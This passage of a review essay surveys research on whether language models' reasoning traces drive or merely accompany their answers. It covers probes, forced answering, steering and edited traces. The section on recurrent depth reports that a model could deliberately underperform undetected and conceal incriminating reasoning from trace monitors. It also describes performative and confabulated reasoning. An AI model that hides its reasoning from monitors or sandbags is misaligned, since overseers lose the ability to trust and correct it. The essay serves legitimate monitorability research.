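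Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. They borrow the idea from psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. Recalling facts may also help because language models can use facts in the text much more easily than facts in their weights. *ImplicitHop* (2026) measures this difference by testing three models, with reasoning off, on questions that require a chain of facts. The models were right at least 94% of the time on chains of up to three facts when the prompt supplied them, but only 37–64% of the time on chains of two when they had to recall the facts from memory, even though they had learned every fact involved. Writing out a recalled fact puts it in the text, where the model can combine it with others more reliably.

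### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also recall things that aren't true. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in each trace, and set aside traces that had no facts or that it couldn't verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all true and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

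Much of this difference could come from the questions. A model asked about an obscure author is more likely both to invent facts and to get the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The researchers therefore compared traces on the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces containing false facts and ten without, and dropped those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the model's accuracy in traces with false facts against its accuracy in traces without them, and fitted a line through the points. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

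If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that if the model gets a question right 50% of the time with true facts, it gets it right 42% of the time with a false one. This drop is much smaller than the raw gap, so most of that gap probably came from the difficulty of the questions. Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because some accuracies rest on as few as ten traces. Random error in the accuracy with true facts flattens the fitted line, so the slope could be somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm.

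The labels are also imperfect. The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have marked some obscure but true facts as false. They checked only 20 labels by hand, all of which were accurate.

A deeper problem is that nobody changed the facts in the traces. Two traces on the same question can differ in many ways besides whether the recalled facts are true. For example, the model might retrieve information about an author well in one run, getting both the facts and the name right, and badly in another, getting both wrong. Poor retrieval would then have caused both errors, and correcting the false fact would not necessarily correct the answer. To find out whether a fact affects the answer, researchers would have to alter it in the trace while keeping everything else the same, as in experiments that edit single steps.

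*PHRBench* (2026) intervenes on the prompt rather than the trace. It adds either a true or a false statement to 460 science and programming questions, without revealing the answer. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with false statements than with true ones. This is good evidence that false text can mislead a model, but the gap doesn't measure the size of the harm, since the true statements may have helped. The result also doesn't show that models trust their own false recollections as much as statements in a prompt.

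Correct facts in a trace at least help predict a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that discards any trace that contains no facts or includes a false one. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A real system would need to check every recalled fact, and if it used web search for this, it could look up the answer directly instead.

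Writing a trace can also make an answer worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) concerns cases in which a model answers correctly without a trace but wrongly after writing one. Traces can still improve answers on average despite such cases. The broader claim that making models better at reasoning makes them less reliable about facts has less support. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no comparison under matched conditions that established this claim for any particular method.

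### Facts that prompt an answer and facts that support it

The experiments give good reason to think that recalling facts helps cause correct answers. But a fact can help cause an answer without being evidence for it. Recalling nine names in order can help a model recall the tenth, but someone who knew only those nine would have no reason to think that the next was Birendra. The lengths of the Danube and the Rhine, by contrast, are evidence for which river is longer, because anyone who accepts them can work out the answer.

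In the Nepal case, the answer probably rests partly on a fact stored in the model's weights, that Birendra was the tenth king, which the model reached by listing the kings. The trace may accurately record what the model recalled, but a reader would be wrong to treat the first nine names as an argument for the tenth. Many other facts both aid recall and provide some evidence for the answer. Recalling that the Boardwalk was in Manchester might help a model think of Oasis, and it also slightly supports that answer, since the band came from that city.

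Checking the facts in a trace is a poor way to check the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was wrong 58.6% of the time even when every checked fact in the trace was true. For example, a model can correctly recall an author's birthplace and other books but still name the wrong author for the book in question.

The difference also complicates the tests for the Danube question. A model that becomes unreliable when it can't write out the river lengths may have needed them as evidence, or it may have needed only the extra computation or a reminder of something it had memorised about the two rivers. Testing it with meaningless text of the same length can rule out the need for extra computation, but not the need for a reminder. Swapping the two rivers' lengths is a better test because it reverses what the numbers support while keeping the trace equally long and on the same topic. If the answer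 also changes, neither extra computation nor a reminder of the topic is enough to explain it. Gekhman and colleagues removed and replaced whole sets of facts but did not make this kind of change.

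## Has the model settled on its answer before it finishes searching?

Experiments on recall mostly compare answers given with and without a trace. Researchers can also estimate what the model would answer at each point in a single trace. If the model would give the same answer before the search starts, halfway through and at the end, the search probably did not produce it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made such estimates for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

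### Reading an answer before the model gives it

Boppana and colleagues estimated the answer in three ways. One used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations which option it would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct. The researchers trained one probe per layer on traces cut off at random points, so that it would work on incomplete text. A probe that used only a single position did little better than guessing. One that could combine many positions was right 88% of the time for R1 on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all points in a trace.

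Another method was forced answering, which cuts a trace short and makes the model answer. Lanham and colleagues had used it on older models and called it "early answering". Boppana and colleagues closed the reasoning early, started the answer for the model, and recorded the probability it gave to each of the four answer letters.

Finally, a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the question and the trace so far and predicted which option the first model would choose. Boppana and colleagues instructed it not to solve the question, and to make no prediction until the wording favoured an option. When the probe or forced answering gets the answer right well before this monitor does, the first model has information about its answer that it hasn't written down. They call this kind of reasoning performative.

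A probe might work out the answer from the question instead of detecting the model's conclusion. To rule this out, the researchers trained another probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But random labels give a probe nothing to learn, so it would have failed whether or not the original probe was working out the answers itself. Forced answering avoids this problem because it uses only the model itself. However, it shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would answer if it continued. Researchers can estimate the answer it would reach by sampling many continuations from the same point, but Boppana and colleagues thought this would take too much compute for models of this size.

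### How quickly the text catches up

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answering predicted R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The answer could be predicted at well above chance even while the model was still processing the question. The monitor was much less accurate at first but later matched the other two methods. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

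The researchers summarised this by comparing how steeply the accuracy of each method rises over the trace:

$$G = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average slope of an accuracy curve. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole trace, while the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so $G$ is 0.40. When $G$ is near zero, each new piece of text improves both estimates by about the same amount.

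| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between the two tests is very large. Forced answering gives almost the same result, so the contrast isn't an artefact of the probe, which the researchers had trained only on MMLU-Redux and was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast is much weaker for gpt-oss, whose score on the harder test is still about half its score on the easier one.

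$G$ measures the difference in slopes, not the size of the gap. If the probe's accuracy went from 60% to 90% while the monitor's went from 30% to 60%, $G$ would be zero even though the probe was 30 points ahead throughout. R1's score of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that the text disclosed everything as soon as the model had it, and the probe was in fact somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond. The monitor's instructions also affect the score. A monitor told to wait for a clear sign in the text will start with low accuracy on any question, so $G$ will be high whenever the model could have answered without a reasoning trace.

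Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's output. At the start of the trace, the probe had more trouble reading these models' answers than those of the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This is probably because a large model can recall many answers that a small one has to work out. A trace that one model needs to reach its answer might therefore be redundant for another.

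### A trace that repeats an answer and a trace that changes one

Two of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as R1 had read the question, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90%. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate didn't change.

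R1's statement that it needed to recall the term may have been misleading, but it isn't clearly false. The probe can show that B was already the likely outcome, but not that R1 had already retrieved the facts that make B correct. A person can feel sure which option is right and still have to recall why. The three rounds of comparison are harder to defend because R1 had nothing new to compare by the second round.

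The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The line used the syntax of Python 2, an older version in which `print` doesn't need brackets. At the start, the probe gave the highest probability to option B, the answer under Python 2's rules. After R1 had gone through each option, the probe's probability for B rose to about 90%. At step 38, R1 discussed the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's estimate moved to a different answer at about the same time.

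Boppana and colleagues present this as an example of genuine reasoning. It is also a reason for caution in reading the first example, because up to step 37 of the Python trace, the model seemed to have settled on B and to be still writing. The later text changed the answer despite a probability of 90% in the activations.

### Whether expressions of doubt reflect real doubt

If models wrote "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" regardless of their internal state, these phrases would be the clearest case of a search put on for show. To test this, the researchers had Gemini label each step in which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe's reading stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

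R1 made such turns 2.0 times per 100 steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5 times in the others. The rates for gpt-oss were 5.3 and 9.6. This is good evidence that the turns aren't random. But the paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, since they were still about half as common in the consistently confident traces as in the others. Difficulty could also explain much of the difference. Hard questions may make a model both less certain and more likely to write such turns, even if no particular turn corresponds to a change of mind.

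Timing is a better test of whether expressed doubt causes internal changes or reflects them. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked whether reconsiderations clustered in the next ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, which suggests that the internal change came before the text describing it. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, reconsiderations seemed to come before jumps, as they would if writing down a doubt caused the change. That would fit the proposal by Kim and colleagues that later steps can make use of doubt once it is expressed. But the results changed substantially when the researchers altered the length of the window or the size of the jump, so they don't settle whether expressed doubt causes internal changes, reflects them or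 merely occurs in the same traces.

### Pushing a model towards the other answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, acceptable behaviour and sport. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which can write out their reasoning on request but are not reasoning models.

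For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations at the last position before the trace. They averaged these separately for questions that the model went on to answer with "yes" and with "no", and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations on a new question point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The researchers used this to predict answers, and scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were at least 0.988 for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. They were lowest for logic, at 0.69 to 0.88, and logic was also the task on which a trace generally improved accuracy most.

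To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of this direction to its activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ at every position $t$ after the prompt:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These pushes often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in an unrelated direction. The comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction damages a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses at random will reverse about half its yes-or-no answers.

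The steered models also wrote reasoning to go with their wrong answers. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible stated, when steered, that Messi was a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this use of false premises to support a conclusion confabulation. In other cases the premises were true, but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 steered traces and judged that 47 were confabulation, 40 had true premises but an unsupported conclusion, 108 had both false premises and an unsupported conclusion, and five were sound. The first two kinds of failure, which are more revealing, therefore made up less than half of the sample. The labels were fairly stable, with 81.5% unchanged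 when GPT-5-mini classified the sample again.

The confabulated traces show that a model can produce a plausible argument for an answer it was steered toward. They don't show how often a model does so without steering. The experiment also doesn't isolate what the model had concluded before the trace, because the researchers steered it throughout the trace and while it wrote its answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from directly biasing the final words.

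It is also unclear what $\mathbf{w}$ represents. When the researchers translated it into words, they often got general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, rather than answer labels. One question in that task describes a man speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model could recognise the conflict while reading the sentence, which would make its answer predictable before the trace. If it then wrote that iPhones did not exist in 1945, the trace would be accurate but would come too late to produce the answer.

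Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, and got quite different results. Its answers were much harder to predict before the trace on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all tasks. On anachronisms, the researchers could predict the answer well but barely change it by steering along the same direction. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text of their traces, perhaps because reinforcement learning rewards traces that help. The steering method may also not suit such models. Either way, the steering results for small ordinary models are weak evidence about how reasoning models reach their answers.

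### The sentence at which the answer settles

Forced answering can also show where in a reasoning model's trace its answer becomes stable. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They tested the smaller gpt-oss model, Qwen3-14B and a version of Gemma 4 on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

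Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Models reached the boundary at very different points. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss after 43–68%. Boppana and colleagues had emphasised task difficulty, but Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more.

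Before the boundary, many traces passed through one or more intermediate guesses, which the model held with fairly high confidence (0.69 on average in gpt-oss on one mathematics test) and later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The same wrong guesses tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again. This part of the search seems to help determine the answer. The researchers made this finding more likely by leaving out questions that the model answered correctly without a trace, so their results don't apply to cases like the "New World Order" question.

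After the boundary, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but their forced answers hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss's traces on competition mathematics by up to five in either direction. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers intact, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. When they changed half the numbers, 27% of answers stayed the same for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

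The comparison favours the later text, because in that condition the model still had all of its original reasoning up to the boundary. Even so, corrupting half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model was evidently still taking the later text into account, although that text had simply agreed with the earlier text before it was corrupted.

Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers can identify the final answer, and the point at which a model settled on it, only once the trace is complete. If a late check had overturned the answer, researchers would have counted the old answer as an intermediate guess and probably placed the boundary later. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that the answer passed, so it is unsurprising that they had little effect. This doesn't show that they could not have had one. Scalena and colleagues caution against treating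 the later text as useless. They note that forcing an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating, and that their method misses changes in probability that leave the preferred answer the same.

### An early answer can still be open to revision

Suppose a probe gives "yes" a 95% probability before a model has written anything about the Danube and the Rhine. The model then recalls both rivers' lengths, which confirm the answer, and the probability stays at 95%. It would also stay there if the model ignored the lengths, so early decoding is no better than leaving out the lengths at showing whether the model used them to check its answer.

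Averages across many traces don't help much either. Suppose a model has the right answer to 95 of 100 questions before it starts searching, and its search corrects the other five. Its answer would stay the same in 95 traces. If the search did nothing, its answer would stay the same in all 100. The average curves for the two cases would look nearly identical, although in the first case the model checks every answer. The useful evidence is in the few traces where the early answer was wrong, such as the one about Python.

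Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping R1's traces as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. So most of the text after that point made no difference to the outcome, though this is only a rough measure of how often late corrections matter. The lost accuracy could come from corrections the model had no chance to make or from the probe's mistakes.

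Cox and colleagues came closer to a direct test, though only on the small ordinary models. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they replaced the trace with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Score for predicting the answer before the trace | Answers that changed without the trace | Answers that changed with a misleading trace |
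|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the trace, and the models rarely needed the trace to reach it. Yet a misleading trace changed the answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms early but is "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can still give it up. This is consistent with the models using the trace as a check, but they might also go along with whatever argument appears in their own output. In either case, the search can change an answer that was predictable before it began. On acceptable behaviour, where the answer was just as predictable, the models resisted misleading traces much more often, so early predictability isn't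 a measure of how firmly a model holds its answer.

Cox and colleagues point out that if a model is confident in its early answer but makes a mistake halfway through a trace, it may do better to return to that answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion. If it did, the displayed argument would be a poor guide to the basis of the answer, although the answer would be more reliable.

### Recurrent depth and computation outside the text

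How much a model can settle before it writes depends partly on how much it can compute in one pass through its layers. A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, sends each token through them only once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the resulting limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that a model can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026).

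Recurrent depth, also called looping, raises this limit by sending a token through some of the same layers several times. For example, if a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers three times, each token would go through 100 layers' worth of computation with no additional weights. The results pass from one loop to the next as activations, which do not appear in the trace.

In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source who identified the technique as recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of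 Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses…*, adds that the technique applied to only part of the model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the safety researchers Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

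If Pachocki's figure is right, looping has at most roughly doubled the number of dependent steps that Astra can take between one token and the next, compared with GPT-4. Astra would still have to work through long derivations in the trace. But a factual question may need only a few steps, such as recalling two river lengths and comparing them, and the added depth could let Astra follow somewhat longer chains of facts without the trace. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Subramani's informal test is consistent with this, though the test can't separate the effects of looping and better training.

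OpenAI's documents confirm that Astra's traces are a less reliable guide than its predecessor's, but don't mention recurrent depth. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, states that Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. The company found no sign that Astra encoded hidden reasoning in ordinary text.

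Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring traces was diminishing for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with communication and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". The last reason is the most relevant to early answers. A model that learns more facts and uses its existing layers better can answer more questions before it writes anything, even if its depth stays the same. The reported architecture may therefore contribute to the problem, but avoiding it would not guarantee that a model searches before settling on an answer.

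Researchers could in principle use probes to read an early answer from a looped model's activations, as they can with R1. But Astra's weights are not public, unlike those of R1 and gpt-oss, so researchers outside OpenAI cannot run that test on it without the company's help.

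## Does altering a step of the trace alter the answer?

Cox and colleagues edited traces to imply the opposite answer, and the small models they tested often gave that answer. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular step, researchers can change that step and keep the text before it the same. In the Danube example, they might change the river's length from 2,850 kilometres to 850 and check whether the model still answers that the Danube is longer than the Rhine.

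### Early tests on short traces

Lanham and colleagues developed several tests of this kind in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Their 175-billion-parameter model wrote 100 traces, typically four sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The researchers used forced answering after every sentence. They also had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the first model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the first model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%.

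How often the trace changed the model's answer varied widely by test, from less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions to more than 60% on algebra word problems. Inserting mistakes into the trace produced almost the same ranking of the eight tests. This ranking had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On one set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet only the algebra answers depended on it more.

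Larger models seemed to depend less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models depended less on the trace when they were larger and when the sums were shorter. This is probably because more capable models can answer more questions without a trace.

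Lanham and colleagues also had a model that had not seen the question reword the beginning of each trace. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of a trace did not seem to come from information hidden in its exact wording. They acknowledge that they could not verify what any of these tests showed, because they had no independent way of knowing how the tested model reached its answers.

### Making a model continue from an error

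Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a similar test to study how the effect of a mistake depends on how hard the task is. They altered one step of a trace, removed everything after it and made the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model without reasoning training. It answered school word problems (GSM8K), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and difficult reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard).

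The researchers kept only traces that had at least three steps and ended in a correct answer. They altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation, and on the other tests they inserted a false statement, such as one that ruled out the correct option. A language model then sorted the 21,238 continuations. A continuation was classed as ignoring the error if it carried on correctly without comment, correcting it if it pointed out the problem, and following it if it ended with a wrong answer.

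| Test | Accuracy on unaltered questions | Ignored the error | Corrected the error | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The division between ignoring the error and correcting it is unreliable. The language model that sorted the continuations classified between 4% and 89% of those that reached the right answer as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed perfectly on which continuations followed the error. In a random sample, they put the rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% in the original labels, because the scoring program had marked some correct answers as wrong. The order of the three tests stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

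GSM8K was the easiest test and the only one with altered numbers, so the table can't show which difference mattered. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a set of harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The next table gives the share of continuations that followed the error.

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
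| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error misled the model more often on the harder problems. In a statistical analysis of all their continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The 0.8% figure understates the effect of the kind of error, which made a difference of 46 percentage points on the harder arithmetic. They also measured difficulty by ranking four groups of questions, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty.

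They consider the differences within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because its questions all have the same format and were tested with the same kinds of false statement. Gemma followed the error 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in "global facts", a set of questions about the state of the world. This result bears most directly on searches for facts. It suggests that a false statement in the trace has more influence when the model is less able to recall the truth.

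The size of a numerical error made little difference, but its position mattered. Across all tests, the model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through a trace and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through, partly because an early error leaves more steps to go wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also corrupts individual steps, to find where in a trace their influence peaks. Like Jia and Mu's study, it uses only traces that ended in correct answers, so neither study covers traces that ended in wrong answers.

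Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests, followed errors more often on each of them. A 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family followed only 5.1% of the errors on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. This model learned by imitating R1's output, without reinforcement learning of its own, although Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning with making it check its work. They altered steps in the worked solution that follows the trace, when the model had already done most of its reasoning, so the low rates don't show how it would respond to an error in the trace itself.

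### When the answer stays the same

Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish errors that the model corrected from errors that it ignored. But a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" must have read the altered step and compared it with the question. Similarly, if a model read that the Danube was 850 kilometres long and replied that this couldn't be right, the trace would have influenced what it wrote next even though its answer stayed the same.

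Even when a model ignores an error in its trace, we learn little about the rest of the trace. In a word problem, the question still contains the original numbers, so the model can redo the altered step without showing it. An earlier part of the trace may also contain the same information. The result shows that the answer did not depend on that sentence as originally written, but the model might still fail with no trace at all.

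A changed answer is stronger evidence, but the altered step is usually something the model would not have written. Jia and Mu give the example of a sentence asserting that "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". A model that follows such a sentence may be deferring to a confident assertion, as it would with any text in its prompt, so the changed answer doesn't show how much weight the model gives to steps it writes itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by resampling, in which the model writes its own replacement for a step.

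The models' size also limits these findings. If larger models can do more without their traces, as Lanham and colleagues found, current models may have lower rates than Gemma and Llama on the same questions. On questions that are hard for current models, the rates might be similar.

### Removing steps from frontier models' reasoning

Researchers can also delete a step without replacing it. A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it is given only that step of the reasoning. Suppose a trace has three sentences, giving the Danube's length, the Rhine's length and the conclusion that the Danube is longer. If deleting either length changes the answer but deleting the conclusion does not, two of the three steps are necessary. If the model gives the same answer from the conclusion alone but not from either length alone, one of the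 three is sufficient.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, combine the two fractions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}) = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.44$$

A high score means that most steps are needed and few are enough on their own. However, the test deletes a sentence but leaves the later ones in place. If the trace still contains "so the Danube is longer", the model doesn't need the lengths, even if it originally used them to reach that conclusion. Jia and Mu avoided this problem by making the model continue from the altered step.

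Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, many of them commercial models without public weights. They deleted sentences from the step-by-step explanations the models wrote on request, not from hidden reasoning, and left the question in the prompt. The table gives the average share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer.

| Model | Judging whether a film review is positive | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
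| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their steps, but the evidence for this is weak. The DeepSeek model in the table is another one that learned from R1's output. The argument is also circular, because the paper classes Grok 4's reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning on the grounds that its steps had little effect, although xAI had not disclosed how it trained the model.

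The figures for o4-mini are also suspicious. When it saw a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although with two possible verdicts, guessing would match about half the time. Probably most of these trials produced no usable answer and the scoring program counted them as changes, which would inflate the necessity figures as well. The researchers found a similar error on a news-classification task, where correcting the program that extracted answers reduced Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

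The low figures are more believable, but they don't show that the reasoning was useless. If a trace supports its conclusion in two independent ways, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity can be zero. Basu and Chakraborty mistakenly reply that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning to explain a necessity of 0.1%. Kimi-K2.5 may be a real example of this redundancy. It solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with written reasoning and only 2% without, yet deleting one sentence changed just 1.4% of its answers. But its direct answers may have had formatting problems, since it also got almost none of the film reviews right without reasoning.

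When all the evidence points the same way, a model can reach the same answer without any one piece of it. In an experiment with invented film reviews, deleting a sentence of reasoning changed 3% of Claude Opus's answers and 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's when the review contained a single clue. The figures rose to 35% and 28% when the review combined opposing clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

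### Editing the findings behind a verdict

Fact-checking systems often have a model break a claim into yes-or-no questions, answer each one and then give a verdict. Users expect that they can correct one of those answers and get a new verdict. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with 12 models on four tasks: fact-checking, marking chemistry answers against a list of criteria, checking statements against tables and predicting the output of a short program. In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate findings into the final answer, so every edit to the findings has one correct consequence.

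On the fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own findings 72% of the time on average. They agreed both before and after the researchers reversed some of the findings only 49% of the time. Part of this drop occurs because the second figure requires the model to pass two checks instead of one. The largest Qwen3 model gave a clearer result. Its predictions matched its own account of a program's execution 74% of the time, but only 17% of the time after the researchers altered a value in that account. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models worked out the result from the program itself, which was still in the prompt.

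Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one. But the corrections all came from cases where the model's original findings were wrong, so those cases may have been harder.

Almost all the inconsistency disappeared when the researchers had a separate program apply the rule, so that the model only had to pass it the edited findings. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original failure came from difficulty in applying the rule. That is plausible for the marking task, which involves adding up weighted scores. But this setup makes the verdict depend on the findings by design, so the result is better evidence of how to build a dependable system than of what a model does unaided.

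Stronger instructions were less effective. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the findings as "the ultimate truth" reduced its fact-checking score from 31% to 21%. Rejecting an inserted finding may be partly reasonable if the finding is false and the model already has the correct information. But it undermines the assumption that the displayed findings determine the verdict. The experiment was run with Qwen3's reasoning mode off, so it did not test whether a long trace would help.

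### Changing activations instead of words

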